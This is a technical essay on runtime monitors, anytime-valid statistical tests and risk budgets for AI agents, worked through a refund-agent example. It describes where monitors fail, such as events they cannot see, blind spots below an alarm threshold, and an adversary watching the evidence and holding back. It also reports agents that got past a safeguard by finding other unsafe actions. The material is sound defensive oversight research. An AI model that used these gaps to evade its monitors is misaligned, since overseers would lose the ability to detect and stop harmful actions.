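A monitor that can only stop a program observes one execution, so it can enforce only requirements that each execution meets or breaks by itself. It has no information about later steps, so it can't allow a breach that one of them might repair, because the program might end first. It must also reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Any requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

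The mechanism can be simple. To prevent double refunds, for example, the monitor keeps a list of refunded orders and checks it before each payment. If the order is on the list, the monitor stops the agent. Otherwise, it adds the order to the list and lets the payment through.

Schneider also gives an example from commerce, similar to the refund agent, in which a seller may do nothing except provide the service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop a seller who tries to do something else, but the seller can still stop and keep the money. Likewise, the retailer can prevent its agent from moving on to other work before it has paid an approved refund, but stopping the agent cannot make it pay.

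A monitor that halted every agent at launch would prevent every double refund, because a stopped agent commits no further violations, although stopping can itself do harm. To rule out such useless solutions, researchers usually require both soundness and transparency. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) defines soundness as preventing incorrect executions and transparency as leaving correct ones unaltered.

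Even so, monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. Suppose the retailer must pay each approved refund within three days. At the end of the third day, an unpaid refund is still on time, so a transparent monitor may not intervene. The next tick breaks the rule. A monitor can easily detect this violation, but it cannot prevent it by halting the system, because the clock keeps running.

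Time limits aren't always a problem, though. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure". The monitor can block the login, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock.

### Holding back, adding and replacing actions

A monitor with more powers can enforce more requirements. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the series is complete and valid, much as databases handle transactions.

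For example, the retailer may require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation to the customer. This isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still come. A monitor that can delay payments enforces the requirement by holding each one until the agent produces the confirmation. Ray (2026) uses this requirement in *What Can Be Enforced?* to show that a monitor that must decide on each payment at once may either allow a payment that the agent never confirms or block one that it would have confirmed. Ray also proves that replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one doesn't make more requirements enforceable. Replacement can still make enforcement less disruptive. *MENTOR*, for instance, responds to a blocked call with corrected arguments or the name of a call that the agent must make first.

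Holding actions back works only if nobody outside needs to see them in the meantime. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. The retailer's agent would have this problem if its confirmation had to quote a transaction number from the bank.

Overlapping tasks can also prevent a monitor from enforcing a rule. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the last one obeys the rule, but its resources are never all closed at once, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it has held back. At 1,000 requests a day, the retailer will nearly always have one open. However, the proof assumes that the monitor must reproduce every compliant execution exactly. If the retailer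 doesn't require this, it could let the monitor pay any approved refund that the agent has left unpaid for ten days.

Whether the monitor could do so depends on what it controls. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort events by whether a monitor can prevent them, add them, do both or do neither. The retailer's monitor could block refunds, and could also issue them if it had the payment credentials. It can add a delay before the agent handles a request, but can't remove one that has already happened. If a courier loses a parcel, the monitor can only record the loss.

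### Whether the monitor gets the right events

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant event and can act before it takes effect. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a theory of when people may rely on AI systems, states that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

Schneider warns that the first difficulty is finding all the events. A rule against sending messages after reading a file fails if the program can send messages in a way the rule's author overlooked. The term "refund" has the same problem. The agent might compensate a customer twice for one order by paying once and then issuing a discount code or sending a replacement under a new order number. A monitor that checks only payments would miss the second compensation in either case.

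The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. Lanotte and colleagues protect industrial controllers with monitors on physically separate devices that have no internet or USB connection. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment plant with five kinds of malware. The separation is practical because the monitor's job is small. Engineers can keep updating the complicated controller while the rules on the separate device stay the same.

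Sometimes the record doesn't contain the necessary event. Bollig describes systems in which an execution with a hidden fault produces the same observations as one without it, so no monitor can distinguish them. A customer who falsely says a parcel never arrived may leave the same record as one who is telling the truth. If the courier later supplies a delivery photo, the monitor can detect the wrong payment, but only after the money has gone. Bollig also shows that a fault may be certain to be detected eventually, with no limit on how long detection takes.

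### Payments are easy, honesty is hard

Rules about tool calls suit monitors well, because software already records which tool the agent called and with what arguments. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. Software can check two of them exactly. It needs only a running total to check a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and a yes-or-no flag to check a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The third rule forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The record has no field for whether a text contains personal data, so another model has to judge that, and it will make mistakes.

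Those mistakes can be serious. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions, of which 35 were violations, and looked for thresholds that would keep the share of missed violations below a target. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges wrongly blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. With a target of 5%, the only acceptable threshold for any judge was one that blocked everything. The 5% result is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only about half of the 35 violations, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee 5% even for a perfect judge. The instructions also lacked the context that a real monitor would have. But the retailer would still have to choose between missing more violations and blocking more customers.

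Honesty is even harder to monitor. "The agent never deceives a customer" may be a safety property, but software doesn't record deception as an event. The retailer could have a second model compare each of the agent's statements with the order record. This measured proxy would catch false statements about orders, but it would miss true statements chosen to mislead and would flag honest mistakes. A year without reported violations would therefore be evidence of honesty only to the extent that the proxy matches it.

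When a monitor can't check a requirement, it can enforce a stricter one that it can check. Schneider notes that enforcing a stronger rule also enforces the weaker one, but forbids harmless behaviour too. The retailer can't observe whether a stranger uses a leaked address to harass a customer, because that happens outside its systems. It can forbid the agent to send anyone an address, but this would also frustrate customers who want to check their own.

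Suppose a fairness rule says that customers with the same facts must get the same decision, whatever their names. It takes at least two decisions to break this rule. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that some requirements on AI agents can be checked only by comparing several runs, so a monitor that judges each run separately cannot enforce them without false alarms. A monitor that stores past decisions could make the comparison, but real customers rarely file requests that differ only in the name.

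Someone also has to turn the requirement into a rule the monitor can check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A mistranslated rule is in one respect worse than a missing one, because the monitor will enforce the wrong rule and report that the system meets the requirement.

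Even a correct rule about single actions may not achieve what its author wanted. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a breach, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate most of their main findings, which rest on one or two studies each, as very uncertain. But the result fits the theory, in which a monitor enforces the rule as written and cannot make the agent do its job well.

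### What this leaves to certification

Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, suggests splitting a large requirement into parts, enforcing at runtime those that can be enforced that way and verifying the rest before deployment. Analysis before deployment is not subject to Schneider's limit because it can cover all of a program's possible executions, including those that never end. For example, an auditor could prove that the retailer's queueing software never drops a request, but nobody can yet prove that the language model will decide the request correctly. *SoK* calls verification of whole systems that contain a language model impractical at present, and describes runtime checks as a complement to verification.

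To check fairness and honesty, the auditor can create test cases that don't arise in ordinary business. They can repeatedly submit the same request under two names, or ask the agent questions whose true answers would cost the retailer money. People can then read and label the replies, and the auditor can also use these labels to estimate how often the proxy for honesty is wrong.

Someone also has to audit the monitor, checking that every kind of compensation passes through it, that the agent can't change the monitor's rules, and that a blocked payment stays blocked. These are validity conditions like any others, and they can stop holding as soon as the retailer gives its agent a new tool.

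An audit before launch can let a monitor reach verdicts that the record alone wouldn't support. In one of Bollig's examples, the system can't fail once a certain event has occurred, so a monitor built with that knowledge can then return "satisfied" for "no error ever occurs". If the auditor has proved that the payment server permanently closes each order after one refund, the retailer's monitor can return "satisfied" for order 5512 as soon as the order closes.

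## How to monitor continuously without a growing risk of false alarms

The retailer wants an alarm if its agent's probability of wrongly paying a refund rises above 1%. Staff could check every refund, run a statistical test on each day's results at the usual 5% level, and raise the alarm whenever the test finds the error rate significantly above 1%. If the agent's true rate is exactly 1%, the test gives a false alarm on 5% of days. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Over 90 days it is 99%.

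Testing the whole record to date, instead of each day by itself, has the same problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on monitoring risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If someone checks the results after every case and acts on the first bad one, the sample size depends on the data.

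*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from a common industry practice, which is to repeat a test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new result comes in. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset where Li did introduce a change, the test raised an alarm before the change happened.

Making each daily test stricter can keep the total false-alarm probability within 5% over any period. If the retailer halves the allowed probability every day, the test on day 30 may give a false alarm only once in 21 billion times. If the allowed probability shrinks with the square of the day number instead, the limit on day 30 is still one in 30,000. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that such corrections make the tests much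 less sensitive, because they ignore how much data successive tests share. An anytime-valid test avoids this loss because its false-alarm probability applies to the entire period of operation, however often anyone checks the results.

### A bet against the agent

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains these tests using a gambling analogy. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the claim that the system is within its limits. The bets must be fair, meaning that the gambler can't expect to make money if the claim is true. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the claim is probably false.

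For the refund agent, the reference rate is 1%, and the gambler bets on an alternative of 5%. The gambler's money serves as the evidence. After each case, the monitor multiplies it by the outcome's probability under the alternative and divides it by the outcome's probability under the reference rate. A wrong payment multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 = 0.9596. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. Two wrong payments in the first seven cases are enough to trigger the alarm, as are three in the first 47 or four in the first 87.

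If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance of a false alarm. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't be expected to grow, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 unit and quit as soon as they have 20. Their average holding can't be expected to exceed 1, because no bet favors them. But if more than 5% of them reached 20, their holdings alone would bring the average above 1.

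This argument doesn't depend on how long monitoring lasts, so the retailer can check after every refund for years. (For this test the false-alarm probability is closer to 3%, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.) The guarantee also holds whenever the auditor decides to stop, and under adaptive sampling, where the auditor chooses what to examine next based on the results so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds its tests on this property.

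Kurečka and colleagues use the same idea to check a validity condition. A proof that an autonomous agent is safe usually relies on a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, which gives a range of probabilities for what happens next. Their monitor bets against that model. They prove that, for the broad class of models they study, given any monitor with a valid false-alarm guarantee, there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every possible record.

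### How long detection takes

Suppose the agent's true error rate is 5%. Because the evidence multiplies, it is easier to add up its natural logarithm. Each wrong payment adds ln 5 = 1.609, and each correct decision subtracts 0.0412, so the average gain per case is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 20 = 3.00. If the agent is bad from the start, this takes roughly 3.00/0.0413 ≈ 73 labelled cases, meaning cases for which the monitor has the right answer. The exact average is about 87, again because the evidence overshoots. Either way, the retailer would know within a tenth of a day's business, provided that staff label every case immediately.

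The test is much worse at detecting smaller rises. One wrong payment adds as much evidence as 39 correct decisions take away, so the evidence tends to grow only if more than one case in 40 is wrong, a rate of 2.5%. Singh gives the general formula for this threshold as a/(a + b), where b is the gain from an error and a is the loss from a correct case. At a true rate of 2%, twice what the retailer permits, the alarm has less than a 45% chance of ever sounding. An agent could wrongly pay 20 refunds a day for years without triggering the alarm, and the monitor would still meet its guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

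The retailer could instead bet on a 2% alternative, which lowers the threshold to about 1.4% but makes the monitor slower to react to a large rise. The table uses the same approximation as the 73-case figure.

| True error rate | Cases to alarm, betting on 5% | Cases to alarm, betting on 2% | Half the money on each, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | No reliable alarm | 7,500 | 9,300 |
| 2% | No reliable alarm | 765 | 943 |
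| 3% | 362 | 274 | 337 |
| 5% | 73 | 120 | 89 |
| 10% | 24 | 50 | 30 |

In the last column, the gambler puts half a unit on each alternative and never moves money between them. The total is an average of two fair games, so it is also fair, and Ville's inequality still applies at 20. The alarm sounds at the latest when one of the two bets has multiplied its stake by 40. At a true rate of 5%, splitting the stake takes 17 more cases than betting everything on 5%, but this seems worthwhile because it closes most of the gap below 2.5%.

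### Many alternatives at once

Singh's mixture monitor divides the money among as many alternative rates as there are cases to watch, evenly spaced between the reference rate and 100%. For 1,000 refunds, the rates are roughly 1.1%, 1.2% and so on up to 99.9%. Splitting the money a thousand ways delays the alarm, because the best single bet must now grow 20,000-fold to trigger it by itself. At a true rate of 5%, this takes at most about 240 cases, although neighbouring bets also win and bring the alarm forward.

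In return, Singh can bound the harm. Let H be the number of cases, p₀ the reference rate and α the false-alarm probability, and suppose the alarm stops the system for good. The number of errors in excess of the reference rate is then at most

√( (H/2) × [ ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀) ] ) + 1.

With 1,000 cases, a 1% reference rate and a 5% false-alarm probability, the bound is about 133. The retailer already tolerates ten errors in 1,000 cases, so the total could reach 143, which is a weak guarantee for one day's refunds. The bound is this high mainly because the last term in the brackets becomes large when the reference rate is small.

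The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so it is tighter relative to the number of cases over longer periods. For a year of 365,000 refunds it is about 2,700, which is some 20 times as many errors for 365 times as many cases. It also holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one an adversary arranges while watching the evidence. A monitor with a single alternative can't guarantee this, because a steady error rate in its blind spot adds excess errors in proportion to time. Singh calculated the worst expected excess over 100 cases in two robot simulations with much higher reference rates. The mixture monitor's figures were 13.7 and 14.5, compared with 35.2 and 24.4 for a monitor with one alternative.

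The theorem assumes that the monitor receives true outcomes and that nobody restarts the system after an alarm. Its false-alarm guarantee also requires the normal error rate to stay at or below the reference rate. If the normal rate is well below the reference rate, an attacker can add errors to make up the difference. An agent that normally makes two errors in 1,000 cases could make ten without exceeding the retailer's limit, and the 133 would be in addition to those ten.

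Singh then tried the monitor on a simulated banking agent, in 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each. Without monitoring, the agent committed an average of 12.00 security violations per deployment. With the mixture monitor, it committed 3.81, a fall of 68%, and the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments. With a monitor that used a single alternative, it committed 4.71. The mixture's advantage of 0.90 violations was modest, but its 95% interval, from 0.42 to 1.35, excluded zero.

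Much of the reduction in violations came from executing fewer tasks, with the average falling from 24.00 to 12.21. At the old rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would still have produced about six violations. The actual number was lower, perhaps because the adversary could see the evidence and had a reason to hold back. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 undisturbed deployments, but 48 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm probability of up to about 6%.

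### Monitoring the error rate of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied anytime-valid testing to the error rates of deployed models. Earlier monitors mostly looked for any change in the data, and many changes are harmless. A shoe sale changes the mix of the retailer's refund requests, but no alarm is needed if the agent handles shoe refunds just as well as other refunds.

Before launch, the developer tests the model on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound on its original error rate. During operation, the monitor keeps a lower bound on the average error rate since launch that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen by the developer. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method works for any measure of loss with a finite maximum.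 The data can keep changing as long as the cases are independent, and the right answers can arrive late or for only some cases.

In one experiment, they tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They fed it images in batches of 50 and repeated each setting 50 times. Undistorted images caused no alarm. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it probably looks the mildest to a human. In another test, a model that gives a set of possible labels for each photograph became significantly less reliable only in the thickest of three levels of artificial fog. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised an alarm for every distortion and every level of fog.

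The margins in these experiments are too wide for the refund agent. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before launch, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another five. The retailer would do better with a fixed limit of 1%, which the method also permits.

A running average is also slow to reflect a sudden change, because it counts old cases as much as new ones. Suppose the agent errs in 0.5% of cases for a month, and then its error rate jumps to 5%. The average since launch passes 1% only after another 3,750 cases. The simple betting test takes even longer, because the gambler has been losing money all month. The gambler would need about 24,000 cases at the new rate, or 24 days, to recover the losses and reach 20.

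The gambler can avoid this by betting less while the agent does well. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), Timans, Verma and colleagues multiply the evidence after each case by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is the loss between 0 and 1, ε is the limit and λ is the stake. The refund test is the special case with a fixed λ of about 4.04. In their version λ may depend on all earlier results, so it can fall towards zero in quiet periods, when there is little to win. They test whether the expected loss exceeds the limit at any step, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average. The guarantee holds under any kind of change in the data, but the monitor needs the right answer after each decision. The guarantee also covers only a setting chosen in advance, so a company that runs the monitor on many settings and keeps switching to whichever looks best has no guarantee.

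Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another option, restarting, which begins a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be only 20 cases or more. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the retailer would have to set the probability for each test at one in 365,000.

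*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) keeps the lifetime guarantee by dividing the gambler's money among all possible starting times. The bet that starts at case t receives a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. If the retailer applied this scheme to the refund test, the bet that began just after the quiet month would start with a tiny stake but have no earlier losses to recover. It would reach the alarm after about 570 cases instead of 24,000.

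Farran designed the scheme for calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and what happens. About 90% of the claims a model is 90% sure of should be true. The monitor locates each outcome within the model's predicted distribution and ranks that position among the earlier positions. As long as the relationship between forecast and outcome stays the same, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets that a pattern will appear in the ranks.

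In 10,000 simulated streams, the monitor gave a false alarm in 3.8%, below its limit of 5%, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that at first affected only a small part of the inputs. An older detector called ADWIN had fewer false alarms (0.9%) and shorter delays (27, 27 and 115 cases). However, its false-alarm rate covers only the 2,500 stable cases in each stream and would rise with longer use. Four of the other six detectors, run on default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% of streams or more. The retailer may reasonably prefer a detector like ADWIN for a short trial, when a lifetime guarantee matters little.

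Farran's monitor raises an alarm even when calibration improves, and it doesn't flag a model that has been badly calibrated all along. Its guarantee fails if the stream isn't stable at the start. After a long quiet period, it may also miss a change entirely, because new outcomes are gradually added to the record it uses to judge later ones.

### When few right answers are available

All the methods so far need labels, which people must be paid to produce. The simplest way to save money is to label only a sample. If staff check 100 refunds a day, the refund test still needs roughly 73 labelled cases to detect a 5% rate, but these now take most of a day to collect. The sample has to be random, so the retailer can't rely on complaints, since customers who receive money by mistake rarely write in. Labelling mistakes also matter when the limit is this low. If staff wrongly mark 1% of correct payments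 as errors, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of about 1.5%, and a sensitive monitor will eventually raise an alarm.

When human labels are scarce, a second model can label every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the model judges 1.4% of the day's refunds to be wrong. Staff check 100 of those refunds at random and find one wrong, while the model flagged two of the same 100. The model overestimated the error rate by one percentage point in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the day is 0.4%.

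The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. A poor model only makes the estimate noisier and the alarm later. But the correction is wrong if the human-labelled cases don't come from the same population as the rest, for example because staff chose the suspicious ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with one human label for every 15 unlabelled cases and an overall false-alarm probability of 25%, which is higher than the retailer would want. In one test they gave a question-answering model increasingly hard questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the human labels did so at about step 530. With stronger labelling models, the alarm came as early as step 450. On images, the delay between passing the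 limit and the alarm fell from about 200 steps to 160. Machine labels helped, but they replaced only a minority of the human labels.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a model after launch without labels. They first train an estimator to predict where the model will make large errors, and use labelled data from before launch to choose a threshold that separates likely large errors from the rest. The monitor then tracks the share of cases above the threshold. The estimator can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to rank most of the large errors above most of the other cases.

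The guarantee assumes that cases the estimator flags wrongly don't make up a larger share of the total than they did before launch, and nobody can check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, and they report small violations in realistic tests. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, their monitor caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's method caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data with natural shifts across states and years, the new monitor caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, although fewer than 2% of its alarms were false.

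Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. If fraudsters find a story that makes a bad claim look honest, the estimator will give the claim a low predicted error, and the share of flagged cases won't change.

Many companies use a language model to judge another model's work. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the judge. Its provider may update it without notice, so a fall in scores could mean that either the product or the judge has changed. Li distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of old cases with human labels that the judge rescores at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect old cases, so if the judge's scores on them drift away from the human labels, the judge has changed. One betting test monitors the product and another monitors the anchor set. If both raise an alarm within a set interval, the system attributes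 the fall in scores to the judge.

Li tried this with 200 anchors, scoring one for every five new cases. When a newer model version replaced the judge, the system detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the product. The lack of misattribution was partly a result of the setup, because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. In a fairer test, with a stricter scoring prompt and an interval of 300 cases, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

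The system was unreliable with fewer anchors. With 50 anchors and one anchor scored for every 20 cases, it blamed the product for an artificial change in the judge in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor raised an alarm long before the anchors had supplied enough evidence. Even with 200 anchors, the system missed 17 of 60 real product faults on the first dataset. The anchors also stay useful only while their human labels reflect current policy, so if the retailer changes its refund rules, it has to relabel its old cases.

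### When the false-alarm guarantee itself fails

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, put an anytime-valid monitor on a program that continuously corrected forecasts of weather, electricity use, traffic and similar data. The monitor's guarantee requires exchangeable scores, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, about seven of their 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have produced an alarm, but all 135 did, half of them within about 460 steps.

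The software was not at fault, since it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial scores that were exchangeable. But each real forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so neighbouring scores were bound to be similar. Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and all 60 runs still raised alarms. This happened because the program kept learning from its own results, which was enough to make its scores depend on one another. Replacing the monitor with another anytime-valid detector didn't help, as it also raised an alarm in all 135 runs.

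The refund test requires only that, given everything recorded so far, the probability that the next payment is wrong never exceeds 1%. Its cases needn't be exchangeable or even independent. Bursts of errors break this condition. Suppose the agent's long-run error rate is 0.5%, but most of the errors come in the few hours after a new fraud story starts to circulate, when the rate reaches 10%. The test could raise an alarm after a few dozen cases. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the retailer meant its 1% as a long-run average or as a limit at every moment.

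Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also publish how often the monitor raises an alarm on clean data, and run the finished software on data known to satisfy its assumptions. The retailer could do this by replaying a month of refunds that staff have already checked. It should also test what happens after an alarm. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the program correct its forecasts more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the error to 12 times its level without the monitor.

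## How a risk budget turns monitoring into a stopping rule

When a monitor raises an alarm, the retailer has evidence that its agent's error rate is too high, but someone still has to decide how much more loss to accept before stopping the agent. A risk budget sets that limit in advance, and the software blocks or halts the agent when its next action would exceed what remains of the budget.

### What a budget can limit

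The simplest budgets limit resources such as tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls or running time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, proposes a contract that sets execution budgets, which tools an agent may use and when it must undo its changes. Software can count calls exactly, and a cap of 50 calls stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. The cap does little to limit harm, though, because a single call that pays a $5,000 refund can do more harm than fifty that look up an order.

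A loss budget measures harm, usually in money. Harm is closer to what the retailer cares about, but someone has to estimate the loss from each action, often before anyone knows the outcome.

An error-probability budget limits the chance of ever making a certain kind of mistake, such as replacing a good agent with a worse one. The monitor described earlier, which divides a gambler's money among all possible starting times, uses this kind of budget for false alarms.

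### Privacy budgets as an exact case

Differential privacy, which computer scientists defined in 2006, led to budgets in which the amount each answer uses is known exactly. Suppose the retailer lets outside researchers ask how many customers received a refund in March. Its software adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about whether any one customer is in the data. The parameter ε measures how much the answer can still reveal. If two databases differ in one customer, no answer may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. This factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1.

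These small disclosures add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 reveal at most as much as one answer at ε = 1. A privacy filter keeps a running total of ε and refuses any query that would take it past a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, it refuses the eleventh query at 0.1. The filter has to check the total before answering, because nobody can take an answer back. Its guarantee holds even if the researchers choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

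The accounting is exact because the software chooses the noise, and the noise determines ε. Nobody has to guess what the researchers intend or how much an answer will reveal. There is no similar way to calculate how much risk a refund adds, and this is the main difficulty with budgets for AI agents.

### Counting errors or testing a rate

The simplest loss budget for the refund agent counts wrong payments. Suppose the retailer halts the agent at its 16th wrong payment in a day. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% reaches 16 on about 5% of days, so this budget gives false alarms about as often as the daily 5% test described earlier. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would almost never reach the limit.

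At an error rate of 5%, the agent makes its 16th wrong payment after about 320 refunds. The anytime-valid test described earlier needs about 87 labelled cases on average, and by then the agent has made four or five wrong payments. The test reacts sooner because it uses correct decisions as well as errors, while the budget counts only errors.

However, the budget caps the number of wrong payments whatever causes them. The cap doesn't require errors to be independent or to occur at a steady rate, so it works equally well against a faulty update, a new fraud story or an attacker who can see the count. At an error rate of 2%, the budget halts the agent on about 85% of days, while the test that bets on a 5% rate has less than a 45% chance of ever raising an alarm.

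The budget doesn't enforce the 1% limit, though. An agent that made exactly 15 wrong payments every day would never trigger a halt, although its error rate would be 1.5%. A test that bets on a 2% rate would detect this in about a week. The retailer can use the test to monitor the error rate and the budget to limit the damage in the meantime.

The cap also depends on detecting errors immediately. If staff discover each wrong payment only 200 refunds later, an agent with a 5% error rate makes about ten more wrong payments before it stops. If customers' false claims come to light only after several weeks, the daily count barely limits the losses. A budget for such losses has to deduct the charge before the outcome is known.

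### Reserving the loss before the action

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a budget of this kind for companies that run many agents at once. In its main example, 50 agents buy supplies for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to lose at most $250,000 in a trading day. When a supplier announces a price rise, every agent has a good reason to buy immediately. Each order passes its own check, but the total may be far more than anyone approved.

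Software outside the agents first calculates a charge for the order based on its residual loss, the loss that remains after every available refund, repair or reversal. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so a $15,000 order loses $3,750 on average. As a precaution, the software charges the 95th percentile of the possible losses, which is 52% of the value, or $7,800. An agent can't choose a category with a lower charge, because the software identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. If it can't identify the type, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit.

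Next, the software adds the charge to the amounts already reserved or spent. It reserves the charge if the total stays within the budget and refuses the order if not. Suppose $240,000 of a $250,000 budget is already taken when two agents each propose a $15,000 order that carries a $7,800 charge. The first reservation raises the total to $247,800. The second would raise it to $255,600, so the software refuses that order. The check and the reservation happen as one indivisible operation, because otherwise the software could check both orders against the same remaining $10,000 and approve both. The software applies the same check to separate budgets for each agent and its workflow.

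If the order goes ahead, the software confirms the reservation and the charge stays on the account. If the order falls through, the software cancels the reservation and the money becomes available again. A successful later reversal can also restore part of the budget.

In a test on one computer, reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second. But the test kept everything in memory, and a real ledger would also have to write each charge to disk and coordinate between computers.

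### Fifty buyers and one limit

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran 300 simulations of the purchasing agents, each lasting 1,000 time steps. During 50 of those steps, the price alert made each agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. The comparison included a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once observed losses reach the limit.

| Control | Agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the $250,000 limit |
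|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on each agent | 50 | 2.4 |
| Separate checks on each agent | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 50 or 1,000 | about 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker, losses seen at once | 50 | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, losses seen 50 steps late | 50 | 2.2 |

The 50 agents exceeded the limit in all 300 runs with separate checks and in none with the shared budget, which puts the probability of exceeding it under the shared budget below about 1.3% at 95% confidence. The average loss under the shared budget was 0.48 times the limit because the software charged 52% of each order's value to the budget, while the average loss was 25% of that value.

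The 48-fold figure is 20 times the figure for 50 agents because there were 20 times as many agents and the limit stayed the same. A company that expanded this much would probably raise its limit, but the result shows that checks on individual agents don't cap the total. Dividing the budget equally among 50 agents would cap it, but each agent would have only $5,000, too little for the $7,800 charge on a typical order.

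The circuit breaker overshot slightly even with no delay in reporting losses, because it acts only after a loss. With a delay of 50 steps, which was as long as the whole burst of buying, it did almost no better than the separate checks. The retailer's count of wrong payments is also a circuit breaker, and a delay would weaken it in the same way.

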